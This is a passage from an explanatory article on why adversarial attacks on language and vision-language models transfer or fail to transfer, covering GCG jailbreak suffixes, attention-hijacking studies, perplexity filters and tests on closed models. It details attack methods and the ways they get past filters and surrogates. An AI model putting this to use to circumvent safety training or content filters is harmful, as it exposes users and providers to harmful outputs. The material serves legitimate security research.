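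The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 72% of "why" questions. This appears to come from a later experiment in which the researchers queried the ELMo model while deleting words from the trigger and kept the version that worked best, which reached 72.9%. Because the attacker used the target model to improve the trigger, this figure does not measure pure transfer.

### How far do word statistics explain it?

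Models trained on SNLI can often guess the label from single words in the second sentence, because some words are much more common under one label than under the others. Wallace and colleagues measured this with pointwise mutual information,

PMI(word, label) = log [p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label))],

which is zero when the word and the label are unrelated. If a word appears in 1% of all second sentences but in 2.5% of those labelled as contradictions, the ratio is 2.5 and the PMI is positive.

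The trigger words ranked near the top of this list for the labels they produced. To test whether the statistics alone were enough, the researchers skipped the search and inserted words with the highest PMI for contradiction. One model's accuracy on entailment pairs fell from 89.5% to between 1.5% and 3.8%. An attacker could have found a strong trigger by counting words in the training set, with no access to any model. This also explains why triggers transferred so well between the three models, which had all learned from the same data.

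The triggers had much less effect on pairs that were already contradictions, lowering average accuracy by only 8 to 19 points. The researchers suspect that the models treat words shared by both sentences as a sign of entailment. A fixed trigger cannot exploit this shortcut because it cannot add the right shared words to every pair.

Word statistics did not explain the question-answering triggers nearly as well. Triggers built from words that often appear near correct answers did at best slightly better than the false answer on its own. The models seem to have relied on a broader shortcut, choosing a phrase of the right type in the right kind of surroundings. When the researchers cut every question down to its question word, such as "when?", the triggers succeeded on 96% to 100% of questions. When they replaced the false answer in a trigger with a different one and kept the other words, the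 triggers still succeeded 41% to 49% of the time. Word order also mattered, which a simple count of words would not predict.

### Does the same explanation cover language-model prompts?

All the triggers described so far are data-universal. The attacker wants the same wrong output for most inputs, so the trigger can succeed by making the rest of the input irrelevant. Large language models can have this weakness too. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested models that grade answers and found that GPT-4o accepted replies consisting only of punctuation as correct up to 35% of the time. Judges trained specifically to resist such replies had error rates near zero.

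A prompt-universal trigger has a harder task. A suffix that jailbreaks a safety-trained model has to prevent the refusal but leave the request intact, because the attacker wants a different answer to each request.

An early trigger for GPT-2, a language model without refusal training, falls between the two types. Wallace and colleagues optimised a short string to make the model produce racist text. With the string, 63% of samples from the model they built it on were explicitly racist, as were 58% from a version about three times as large. The string worked with different user inputs, but any racist continuation counted as a success, even if it was unrelated to the input.

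In *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) proposed that a universal trigger works because the model represents it much like the text it was optimised to produce. They averaged GPT-2's internal vectors for each sentence, compressed the averages to fewer dimensions, and measured the distances between them. A trigger optimised to produce racist text was closer to racist text, including text not used to build it, than to neutral sentences or positive sentences about the same racial groups. Triggers for two conspiracy theories were close to text about the theory, but this included text arguing against it, which the model sometimes wrote in response.

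The evidence is suggestive, but Subhash and colleagues acknowledge that the distances depend on the compression method. The racist trigger also contained a meaningful word, which could account for some of the similarity. The idea is harder to apply to jailbreaks. A suffix that works on requests about fraud, weapons and harassment cannot represent the text of all the answers. At most, it might represent something they share, such as willingness to comply.

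Experiments on attention explain jailbreak suffixes more directly. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model passes information from earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) to later ones. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) generated 1,200 suffixes for a small Gemma model, each optimised on one harmful request, and tested them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. The suffixes were therefore universal to varying degrees, even though the search did not optimise for universality.

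When the researchers blocked attention from the suffix to the few formatting tokens just before the answer, the attacks consistently failed. They then measured how much of the attention output at the last of these tokens came from the suffix. Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to contribute more, with a rank correlation of 0.55 in one of the later-middle layers. The pattern also held among attempts the model refused, so it was not just a by-product of successful jailbreaks.

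A correlation of 0.55 leaves much of the variation unexplained, but interventions support a causal role for this kind of dominance. Searches that rewarded it produced more universal suffixes. When the researchers damped the strongest attention links from the prompt to the final tokens, attack success fell from 60% to between 9% and 24% on three small models, while scores on general benchmarks dropped by about two points or less. They tested one family of suffixes, and the attackers had not adapted to the damping.

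Ben-Tov and colleagues also found that the suffix nearly eliminated the request's own contribution at those final tokens. This is probably compatible with a jailbreak's need to leave the request intact, because the suffix suppresses the request's contribution only where the model determines whether to refuse. The request is still in the prompt, and the model can use it once it starts writing.

In both types of trigger, then, a fixed pattern outweighs the varying input at the point that determines the output, but for different reasons. The SNLI triggers exploit statistics of the training labels, while a jailbreak suffix interferes with refusal, which developers add through later training. Jailbreak suffixes may offer a closer parallel to the shared directions in image classifiers. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that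 suffix transfer depends most strongly on how far the suffix moves a model's activations away from a direction associated with refusal. Because that direction lies among the model's activations rather than its inputs, the theorems about image classifiers do not automatically apply.

Attention dominance does not explain every text trigger either. Subhash and colleagues found no conclusive evidence that a trigger received disproportionate attention in a sentiment classifier.

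### Cheap to reuse, but open to filtering

Finding a universal trigger takes a lot of computation, but reusing it takes almost none. *FlipJev* (2026) compared reusable triggers with a separate search for each document, on a model that reads documents and returns decisions of a fixed type. One suffix per dataset, chosen from up to 5,000 candidates, flipped the decision on 114 of 264 new documents (43%), while a neutral note flipped none. The separate searches succeeded on 32% and took more computation per document, with up to 2,000 queries each.

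A defender can also look for a fixed trigger, but blocking one known trigger usually leaves many others. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the order of their sample images, they got a different perturbation each time, and any two were almost perpendicular. They then trained a network further on images altered with ten known perturbations. A new perturbation built against the retrained network still fooled it on 76.2% of images, compared with 93.7% before retraining. After a second round of retraining, the rate was 80.0%.

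A filter therefore has to detect what triggers have in common. *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) trained a detector and a second network that repairs altered images before they reach the classifier, and tested both on perturbations made with other networks. For text classifiers, Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, planted weaknesses in the model. An attacker's search tends to find these weaknesses first, and the defender watches for inputs that activate them. The method caught up to 99% of attacks, with false alarms on less than 2% of ordinary inputs in most cases. The method relies on the search reaching the planted weaknesses, so a trigger built on an unrelated surrogate might avoid them.

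For language models, a simple filter measures a text's perplexity, or how improbable the text is according to a language model. If the model gives every word a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. A string of gibberish might have a perplexity of 5,000, but 20 words of it attached to 180 ordinary words with a perplexity of 20 give an overall perplexity of only about 35. Some filters therefore also check the text in short windows, where the gibberish stands out.

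*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) found that existing gibberish-suffix attacks became much less successful when the suffixes also had to look like probable text. Attackers with white-box access who accounted for the perplexity filter could almost always pass the simple version, but they passed the windowed version, which checks text in segments, less reliably. The filters also flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), on Google's defences, notes that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity and can set off false alarms.

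An error rate of one in ten is a serious problem when attacks are rare. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack and the filter catches all of them, it still raises about 100 false alarms for each attack. A 2% error rate would reduce this to about 20.

Perplexity filters also miss triggers made of ordinary language. The words that made the SNLI models fail are common in normal sentences, which is how the models learned to associate them with a label. A filter that blocked these words would block many harmless inputs. Some of the suffixes in *FlipJev* are short readable phrases, and jailbreak templates written by people usually read like normal prose.

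## Do attacks built on open models work on closed ones?

Researchers have shown several times that an attacker who cannot see a closed model's weights can build an attack on a surrogate model and use it successfully against the closed one. Reported success rates range from zero to nearly 100%, partly because the targets differ and partly because the studies count success differently.

### Surrogates for commercial image classifiers

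Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, attacked a classifier hosted by the company MetaMind without knowing its design or training data. The service returned only a label for each image they sent. The researchers used these labels to train a surrogate model, altered images to fool the surrogate, and sent those images to MetaMind.

The difficulty was choosing which images to have labelled. A black-and-white image of only 10 by 10 pixels has 2^100 possible versions, or about 10^30, so an attacker can try only a tiny fraction of them. Surrogates trained on labelled random noise failed to learn the task, so the researchers began with a small set of real examples, such as ten of each digit, and trained a rough surrogate on it. They worked out which small changes to each image would most affect the surrogate's output, made those changes,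 and asked the service to label the new images. After several rounds, the surrogate's decision boundaries, where its labels change, lay close to the target's. The surrogate did not have to be especially accurate as long as these boundaries roughly matched.

MetaMind's classifier misread 84.24% of the altered images. The same approach, with simple logistic regression models as surrogates, caused misclassification rates of 96.19% on a classifier hosted by Amazon and 88.94% on one hosted by Google. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) notes that the attackers did not know which learning techniques Amazon and Google used. The attack also got past defences that had made it harder to build adversarial inputs directly on a model, because a defence on the target does not protect the surrogate.

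These were real commercial services, but the researchers had created the target models on their own accounts. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) notes that customers were meant to train the Google service on their own data. Google had trained its ready-made vision service, by contrast, on large amounts of its own data. The 2016 results therefore show that secrecy alone does not protect a classifier, but they are weaker evidence about large ready-made models. The surrogates also had an unusual advantage because the researchers had trained them directly on the target's answers.

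### The 2023 claim about language models

Training a surrogate from scratch would cost far more for a large language model than for a digit classifier. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used existing open chatbots instead. Their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), searches for a single suffix p that minimises

Σ −log P(y | x, p),

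where the sum runs over harmful requests x and surrogate models, and y is the start of an answer that agrees to the request. The suffix should make every surrogate likely to begin by agreeing, in the expectation that a model that has begun this way will carry on.

"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" targeted only the opening of an answer, because a request can have many suitable answers and the suffix had to work for many requests. The target opening restated the request, since a suffix could otherwise get the model to agree by changing the subject. GCG chooses words in much the same way as the trigger search of Wallace and colleagues, so it needs white-box access, but only to the surrogates.

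Zou and colleagues built two suffixes on two sizes of Vicuna, a chatbot trained on ChatGPT's outputs. They built a third on the same Vicuna models and two sizes of Guanaco, another open chatbot. They used 25 harmful requests to search for the suffixes and tested them on 388 others. The table gives the percentage of test requests on which the attack succeeded.

| What the attacker sent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
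|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Suffix built on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

In the last row, the attacker gets up to four attempts per request, one with each of the three suffixes and one with all three joined together. (The paper's text gives slightly higher rates than its table, 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4.) For PaLM 2, Google's model at the time, the researchers also sampled eight answers to each prompt, so a request had up to 32 chances to succeed. With a single short suffix, the best result on GPT-4 was 34.5%, which was 26.5 points higher than with the plain requests. On Claude 2, trying all four suffixes succeeded on about eight of the 388 requests.

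The result was still striking because the suffixes, mostly meaningless text built on small models, worked on several companies' products and on requests that the search had never used. Earlier attempts to find such attacks automatically had done poorly even with white-box access.

Adding surrogates did not help against every target in the table. Including Guanaco raised the success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6% but lowered it slightly on GPT-4. Joining the suffixes also had mixed effects. The longer string succeeded on 79.6% of requests to GPT-3.5 but only 24.2% of those to GPT-4, which more often failed to interpret the input and returned a request for clarification.

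A longer search could also make transfer worse. The suffix kept improving on the surrogates, but its success on the closed models rose and then fell. Zou and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to details that only the surrogates have. An attacker who watches only the surrogates would not notice when transfer starts to decline.

Zou and colleagues suggested that their attack worked better on OpenAI's models because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's outputs. If so, Vicuna served much the same purpose as the surrogates that Papernot and colleagues trained on a service's labels, except that someone else had already trained it. The results in the table cannot confirm this explanation, because the companies' models differed in many other ways, including their safety training.

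### How the judge and the targets affect the result

Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model made a reasonable attempt to carry out the request, and allowed for human judgement in doubtful cases. Their automatic test looked for phrases typical of a refusal, such as an apology. Such a test counts any answer without these phrases as a success, even one that is harmless or unrelated to the request.

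The suffixes succeeded nearly 100% of the time on several open models that the search had not used, including Pythia-12B. But telling Pythia-12B to start its answer by agreeing worked just as often, so the suffixes' success there is weak evidence that they exploit a weakness the model shares with the surrogates. Success on GPT-3.5 is better evidence, because the same instruction worked on only 5.7% of requests there.

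Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the experiment on a broader set of targets. They chose 13 open models so that no provider could change a target or place a filter in front of it. Six of them, from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families, had gone through preference optimisation for safety, and the other seven had not. Preference optimisation trains a model on comparisons between better and worse answers, whereas ordinary fine-tuning trains it to imitate examples.

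The researchers used three of the surrogate sets from the 2023 work: the smaller Vicuna, both Vicunas, and both Vicunas with both Guanacos. They built three triggers on each set, using 25 varied requests from a version of the original collection with its many near-duplicates removed. In the original, 25 requests contained the word "bomb". Llama Guard, a language model trained to recognise harmful content, judged the answers. The researchers reported how much the rate of harmful answers rose above the rate without an attack, averaged over the three triggers, and recorded any decrease as zero.

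The triggers had some success on two models without preference training, MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B, but not on a third, OpenChat-3.5-7B. They did very badly on the preference-trained models. The average gain was zero on Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and one of the Starling models, and because negative gains counted as zero, this means that no trigger raised the rate on those three. The tests used the same requests that the search had used to build the triggers, which should have favoured the attacker.

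A single trigger could fail on all 25 requests by chance. If the requests were independent, a trigger with a true success rate of 5% would do so about 28% of the time. But it is much harder to attribute to chance the failure of all nine triggers on the same three models, even though the triggers were tested on the same requests. The experiment could have missed a small effect, but not one as large as Zou and colleagues reported for GPT-3.5.

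### Two sizes of Llama 2

Meade and colleagues then built triggers on the preference-trained models themselves. If these models had similar weaknesses, they might be better surrogates for one another than Vicuna was. The triggers did not transfer consistently. Those built on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 failed on the 13-billion-parameter version, and vice versa.

The triggers were often too weak to test whether the two models have different weaknesses, since an attack that fails on its own surrogate is no test of whether another model shares the weakness. Triggers built directly on the larger Llama 2 raised its rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average, or one more harmful answer per 25 requests. When the researchers used both versions as surrogates, two of the three triggers failed on every request to either model.

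Each search ran for at most 24 hours, and many had not found a successful attack by then. Later methods did better with the same kind of access. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) changed the objective to penalise refusals that follow an agreeable opening, and changed how the search chooses word substitutions. The new method succeeded on 100% of requests to the smaller Llama 2, compared with 54% for GCG, which shows that some of Llama 2's apparent robustness came from the limits of the 2023 search. These were direct attacks with a separate suffix for each request, so they do not show that the two sizes of Llama 2 share weaknesses.

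Fine-tuning can teach a model to refuse plain harmful requests without making it robust to attack. Meade and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 2, which has no safety training, on answers from the preference-trained chat version. Across five sets of harmful requests, the new model gave harmful answers only 0.2% of the time when there was no attack, but triggers broke it far more easily than they broke the chat model. A low rate of harmful answers without an attack is therefore a poor guide to whether attacks will transfer to a model.

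### What the re-examination refuted

Meade and colleagues tested on 13 models whether GCG finds transferable triggers reliably, meaning in most runs of the search, and whether a trigger works consistently, meaning on most other models. GCG met neither standard, but they do not claim that transferable triggers don't exist.

They also reproduced part of the original work. Using the earlier judge and a random sample of the original requests, they got similar transfer rates on four open models. They also found transfer to GPT-3.5, but little to GPT-4. The original measurements were therefore sound for at least some of the targets, but the broader claim of universal transfer failed.

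The two studies also combined their results differently, which made them look further apart. Suppose three suffixes succeed on 0%, 0% and 60% of requests. The average is 20%, and the best is 60%. Meade and colleagues reported averages, which describe what a typical run of the search achieves. Zou and colleagues often reported the best suffix or counted a success if any suffix worked, which is closer to what a patient attacker can achieve. An attacker needs only one good suffix, but may have to test many on the target to find it.

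*Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* argues the opposite, that suffixes from GCG are inherently universal and transferable, even when the search uses one model and one harmful request. The two positions may be partly compatible if suffixes vary widely in quality, as the ones Ben-Tov and colleagues tested did. A large batch could then contain several suffixes that transfer well, even though most runs of the search would produce suffixes that transfer poorly.

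### Results on closed models in 2026

Two papers from 2026 compare GCG with newer methods on closed models. The table gives the percentage of requests on which each attack succeeded.

| Target | Tested by | GCG | The paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Xu and colleagues | 30 | 82 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Xu and colleagues | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Xu and colleagues | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 2 Flash | Xu and colleagues | 0 | 4 |
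| GPT-4.1 | Lian and colleagues | 31.33 | 46.67 |
| GPT-5 | Lian and colleagues | 0 | 18.67 |

Xu and colleagues built one suffix on the smaller Vicuna and sent it unchanged to four closed models. Their judging was stricter than in 2023. A text-matching rule removed obvious refusals, GPT-4 Turbo checked the remaining answers, and people made the final decision. The new method was much better than GCG on GPT-3.5 Turbo but only slightly better on the other three. All the rates are multiples of 2%, which would fit a test of 50 requests. If so, the new method succeeded on two requests against Gemini 2, and GCG on none. The test set also included the 25 requests used to build the suffix, so these rates may overstate how well the suffix works on new requests.

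The new method's mean rate is 25% across the four models but only 6% without GPT-3.5 Turbo, so averaging hides the difference between targets. An improved search can evidently make an attack much stronger on an old, vulnerable target without helping much on newer ones.

*LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, preprint, May 2026) reports the only substantial success on GPT-5 in these comparisons. GCG optimises for one fixed opening to the model's answer, whereas this method accepts any answer with the harmful meaning the attacker wants. It also keeps the added text readable, so that it passes perplexity filters. The version that did best on GPT-5 used Vicuna 7B to guide the search.

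The requests came from HarmBench, a standard benchmark for attacks on language models. On GPT-5, the new method had a success rate of 18.67%, while plain requests and six other kinds of attack, including PAIR, all scored 0%. The 18.67% rate is consistent with 56 successes in 300 requests. With that sample size, the 95% interval would be roughly 14% to 23%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference from zero.

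The advantage is much less certain on GPT-4.1. The new method scored 46.67% and the next best attack scored 43.33%, a gap that could easily be due to chance with 300 requests. GPT-4.1 also answered 16.33% of the plain requests, so the new attack's gain over plain requests was about 30 points. On GPT-5, the gain was the full 18.67 points.

The GPT-5 figure warrants caution because it is the best result from four versions of the method that the researchers compared on GPT-5 itself. Two of the other versions scored 16.00% and 16.67%, which suggests that using the target to choose the attack inflated the result only slightly. The fourth scored 1.67%, and an attacker who relied only on open models might not have known to avoid it.

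The judge may have had a larger effect. It first filters out answers containing refusal phrases, then passes the rest to a version of Llama 2 that HarmBench's developers trained to recognise harmful compliance. This is better than phrase matching alone, but the search also appears to use the same two-stage check to identify successful prompts. If the check wrongly accepts some kinds of answer, the search will tend to find prompts that produce them, and the final score will count those errors as successes. A second judge that played no part in the search, or people reading the 56 answers, could show whether this happened.

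Lian and colleagues also claim a mathematical guarantee that coherent prompts transfer between models, but their results show that it may mean little in practice. The method averaged a 99.71% success rate on 26 open models, but even GPT-4.1 resisted more than half of the attacks, and the method failed on four out of five requests to GPT-5. An earlier version, in *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), averaged 89.41% on 18 open models. The rise of about ten points between versions is little evidence of how well the method works on closed services.

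These results do not show a steady decline in transfer as models get newer. GCG scored 0% on GPT-4 Turbo but 31.33% on the more recent GPT-4.1, though the two tests used different requests and judges. The results do suggest that the high rates on GPT-3.5 were unusual. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so even the most recent result in the table is for a model more than a year old.

### Why closed models are hard to study

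When an attack fails on a closed service, the attacker sees a refusal whatever the cause. The target may not share the surrogate's weakness, or the provider may have trained the model to resist this kind of attack. A filter may also have blocked the prompt before the model read it or removed the answer afterwards. With an open model, researchers can rule out a hidden filter or a change to the model during the test.

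Meade and colleagues gave little weight to their own results on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because they could not tell whether OpenAI had patched the models against these triggers, or which filters and hidden instructions the service used. A patch was a realistic possibility, since Zou and colleagues had shared their preliminary findings with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication. Zou and colleagues also say on their project page that providers can often easily patch jailbreaks written by hand.

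A provider may have blocked only the published suffixes, so a new suffix from the same search is a better test of whether the weakness remains. On GPT-3.5, new GCG suffixes built on Vicuna succeeded on 34.3% of requests in 2023 and 30% in the 2026 paper, which suggests that the weakness remained despite any such block. The two figures may be close by coincidence, because the requests, judges and possibly model versions differed.

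Filters make it difficult to tell how much of a service's safety comes from the model itself. If a model complies with a share m of attacked requests and a filter blocks a share b of the harmful answers, the attacker sees a success rate of m × (1 − b). A rate of 18.67% could mean that the model complied 18.67% of the time and the filter caught nothing, or that the model complied 93.3% of the time and the filter caught four out of five harmful answers. The service looks equally safe in both cases, but the second model would be much more dangerous if a company used it without the filter.

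Lian and colleagues attribute the low rate on GPT-5 mainly to the content filter on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. They believe that GPT-5 often began a harmful answer, which the filter then blocked. However, the error message they reproduce as evidence gives the prompt as the reason for the block, so the filter may have acted before the model answered. In that case, a blocked attack is no evidence of how GPT-5 would have responded. GPT-5 itself may be vulnerable even to the attacks that scored zero, because the filter may have recognised and blocked them.

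Successful attacks are easier to interpret than failed ones. If a closed service gives a harmful answer to an attack built on another model, the attack got past the service's filters and its model's training, even if the researcher doesn't know what those involved. The researcher still has to measure how often the same version gives harmful answers without the attack, on the same day, because the service may have changed since an older paper measured that rate.

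Studies are also hard to compare because model versions change. Zou and colleagues specified that they used the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but a name such as "GPT-4" can refer to several models over time. They found that one suffix could succeed on 34.5% of requests to GPT-4, while Meade and colleagues found little transfer to GPT-4 a year later. The later study used different triggers and averaged over them, so the drop does not show that OpenAI had fixed the weakness. Nobody can rerun the original test if OpenAI no longer offers the March 2023 version.

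Many researchers keep testing the models that earlier papers used, which makes their methods easier to compare. Xu and colleagues published in March 2026, seven months after the release of GPT-5, but the newest closed model in their transfer test was Gemini 2 Flash. Such a comparison can show that one attack is better than another, but not how often either would work on the models that people use now. The gap between success rates of 82% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 8% on GPT-4 Turbo shows how misleading results from an older model could be.

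## Why do image attacks on vision-language models often fail to transfer?

A vision-language model (VLM) accepts pictures as well as text and answers in text. Pictures have two advantages over words for an attacker: a search can adjust them by tiny amounts, and they may get past a perplexity filter designed for text. In 2024, two groups tested image jailbreaks on open models and found almost no transfer. There had been good reason to expect it, because attacks on image classifiers transfer and so do some jailbreak suffixes.

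Many open VLMs have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors, a small network called the connector converts these into vectors that the language model can process alongside its word vectors, and the language model writes the answer. Developers usually use an existing encoder and language model, so two VLMs can share both and still have different connectors.

### Image jailbreaks on more than 40 models

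In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied over 40 open VLMs, 18 of which they built themselves. They used the GCG objective with an image in place of the suffix, searching for a single image that made harmful answers to many requests more likely on every surrogate. Claude 3 Opus scored how far each answer was both harmful and useful to someone with the harmful goal, so nonsense did not count as a success.

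The researchers attacked 30 of the models one at a time. Every image succeeded against the model it was built on, usually within a few hundred steps, and worked across many requests. None worked on any other model, even when the two models shared a vision encoder or language model. Safety training made no difference to transfer either.

Using more surrogates did not help either. The researchers formed three groups of eight VLMs and built one image for each group. Each image broke all eight models in its group, even on requests that the search had not used, but failed on every model outside the group. Breaking eight models took about as many steps as breaking one, which suggests that the search could succeed without finding a weakness they shared.

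Schaeffer and colleagues then made the task easier by testing near-copies of the surrogate. All the models started from the same encoder, language model and untrained connector. The table gives the average harmfulness score on each kind of target. The score on the surrogate itself was about 87.5%.

| How the target's training differed | Score without the attack | Score with the attack |
|---|---|---|
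| Additional training data | about 15% | 40% to 60% |
| Two more passes through the same data | about 30% | about 40% |
| An extra first stage that trained only the connector | – | no transfer |

Further training, even on the same data, removed most of the effect. Attacking eight near-copies at once brought the score close to its maximum on most of the remaining near-copies, but had no effect on the model whose connector went through the extra stage. An attacker would rarely have eight near-copies of a closed model.

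Schaeffer and colleagues do not rule out transferable image jailbreaks, and they say a more sophisticated search might have given different results. But they dispute an earlier claim of success in *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model* (Niu, Ren and colleagues, 2024). That paper counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, and did not report how often the target models refused without the attack. Its example of a transferred jailbreak was a request for a fake news article. Schaeffer and colleagues sent the same request to the same target without an image and got a nearly identical answer.

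They suggest two reasons for their own negative result. One is the connector, since changing how it was trained stopped transfer completely. The other is that an image gives the search so much freedom that it can exploit a separate quirk of each surrogate. By their rough count, a 20-token suffix has at most 10^100 possible versions, while an image of the size they used has about 10^2,000,000.

The number of pixels an attacker can change cannot fully explain why these attacks fail to transfer, because universal perturbations of image classifiers also covered many thousands of pixels and still transferred. However, those perturbations had to stay small and the jailbreak images did not, so the tighter limit might have forced the search towards weaknesses that models share. The number of pixels also does not explain why one near-copy of a model resisted an attack that worked on the others.

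### A model without a separate connector

Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* with Chameleon, a family of models trained on pictures and text together rather than built by attaching an encoder to a ready-made language model. Chameleon converts each picture into 1,024 tokens from a fixed vocabulary by rounding vectors to the nearest available token. Rounding blocks the gradient, so the researchers replaced this step with a smooth approximation during the search.

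Their best universal image, built on 10 requests, succeeded on 72.5% of 80 others, compared with 50% for a GCG suffix built on the same number of requests and 2.5% without an attack. The images did not raise the prompt's perplexity, but they also did not transfer to other models. In tests with a separate attack for each request, the image attacks needed about a third as much computation as GCG.

Another of their tests shows that such an image can fail even on its own surrogate. They built a separate image for each request, using the same type of approximation that produced the 72.5% result. These images succeeded 70% of the time with the approximation in place and 0% of the time when the model used its normal conversion. With a second type of approximation, which kept closer to the token vocabulary, the success rate fell less, from 71.3% to 47.5%. The rest of the model stayed the same, so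 changing only how the image was converted into input could disable the attack completely. The 72.5% result probably also depends on the approximation, in which case it overstates what an attacker could do to Chameleon in normal use.

### Two networks that compute the same function

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, co-written by Schaeffer, attributes both failures to where an attack acts. Its central argument compares two networks that give the same output as each other for every input but represent those inputs differently.

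The first network turns an input x into a vector φ(x) and multiplies it by weights w, so its output is w·φ(x). The second uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. The two matrices cancel, so the outputs are equal:

(Qᵀw)·(Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w·φ(x).

If an attacker changes the input from x to x + δ, both networks output w·φ(x + δ), so the attack harms both equally.

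If the attacker instead adds a vector d to the representation, the first network's output changes by w·d. The second network's output changes by

(Qᵀw)·d = w·(Qd).

The two changes are equal only if multiplying d by Q leaves d's effect on the output unchanged, and for most choices of Q it does not.

Suppose the first network represents an input as (3, 5) and outputs the first number, 3. The second network stores the same numbers in the opposite order, as (5, 3), and outputs the second number, also 3. If an attacker adds 2 to the first number in each representation, the first network's output rises to 5, but the second network's representation becomes (7, 3) and its output is still 3. If the attacker instead changes the input so that the first network represents it as (5, 5), the second network also represents it as (5, 5), and both outputs rise to 5.

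The paper also works out how much harm carries over when Q is a random rotation (possibly combined with a reflection). The most damaging change of a given length points in the direction of w. The share of its harm that reaches the second network is then

R = w·(Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and Qw. This cosine plays the same role as the one in Demontis and colleagues' formula, but measures alignment between representations instead of inputs.

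In a space with H dimensions, R averages zero because the change is as likely to push the second network's output away from the attacker's goal as toward it. Its average size, ignoring direction, is about √(2/(πH)). Many language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters use vectors with 4,096 dimensions, which gives √(2/(π × 4,096)), or about 1.2%. By the paper's bound, the chance that R reaches even 10% in either direction is below three in a billion.

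The researchers acknowledge that real networks differ by more than random rotations. The proof also doesn't fully explain why image jailbreaks fail to transfer, because a picture is an input. If two VLMs computed the same function of pictures and text, the first half of the proof would guarantee that every image attack transferred. The researchers therefore assume that text is a VLM's real input and that a picture is closer to a direct change to the language model's internal vectors. This is plausible for models whose language part learned from text before developers attached an image encoder, but the proof does not establish it.

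### Tests on three kinds of model

The researchers first trained ten image classifiers of the same design that differed only in their random initialisation. They then looked for a single perturbation that would make a model classify 20 images of one class as another. A perturbation added to the pixels worked about as well on new classifiers as on the surrogates used to find it, or slightly less well. Perturbations added to the vectors inside the network worked on the surrogates but seldom on other classifiers. Attacks on the first layer occasionally transferred, perhaps because the networks had not yet diverged much there.

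For language models, the researchers used soft prompts, which are sequences of vectors fed straight into the model in place of words. These vectors need not match any real text. The researchers built soft-prompt jailbreaks on eight open models and tested each on other models with vectors of the same length, where the attacks had almost no effect. The attacks' strength on the models they were built on varied a good deal from run to run, which the researchers list as a limitation.

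Soft prompts did transfer between 13 versions of one small Llama model, made by fine-tuning it on three datasets and saving copies along the way. Any two of these versions produced vectors for the same text with an average cosine similarity above 0.9. The average was below 0.05 for models from different developers.

A second measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the overall arrangement of the vectors. It exceeded 0.99 for the fine-tuned versions, but also reached 0.99 for some pairs of independently trained models. CKA ignores rotations, so two models can score highly even if they store the same information along different directions, like the two networks in the proof. A high CKA score is therefore weak evidence that a representation attack will transfer.

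The third set of tests used 16 VLMs from the collection that Schaeffer and colleagues had mainly used. The researchers built GCG suffixes on two VLMs at a time and tried them on the other 14, with no image in the prompt. Success ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the target. It tended to be higher when the target had the same language model as a surrogate, while a shared vision encoder made little or no difference. So text attacks could transfer within a collection where image attacks had not.

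This comparison may overstate how easily text suffixes transfer between well-defended models. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that many of these VLMs use language models without safety training, and that building a VLM can undo such training where it exists. But the image jailbreaks had the same advantage and still failed to transfer.

The researchers ran 100 pictures through the models and compared the vectors at several stages to find where the models diverge. No two VLMs had similar vectors just after the connector. By the last layer, the vectors were similar again in VLMs with the same language model. When the researchers skipped the connector and optimised the vectors that enter the language model, the attacks transferred.

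That result supports the idea that the connector blocks transfer, and it is consistent with the near-copy's resistance to every attack after extra connector training. It does not give an attacker a transferable image, because users of a closed service can upload images but cannot insert vectors behind the connector. The result probably also depends on the VLMs having closely related language models, since soft prompts, which enter at the same point, failed to transfer between unrelated ones.

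### Perturbed images on closed models

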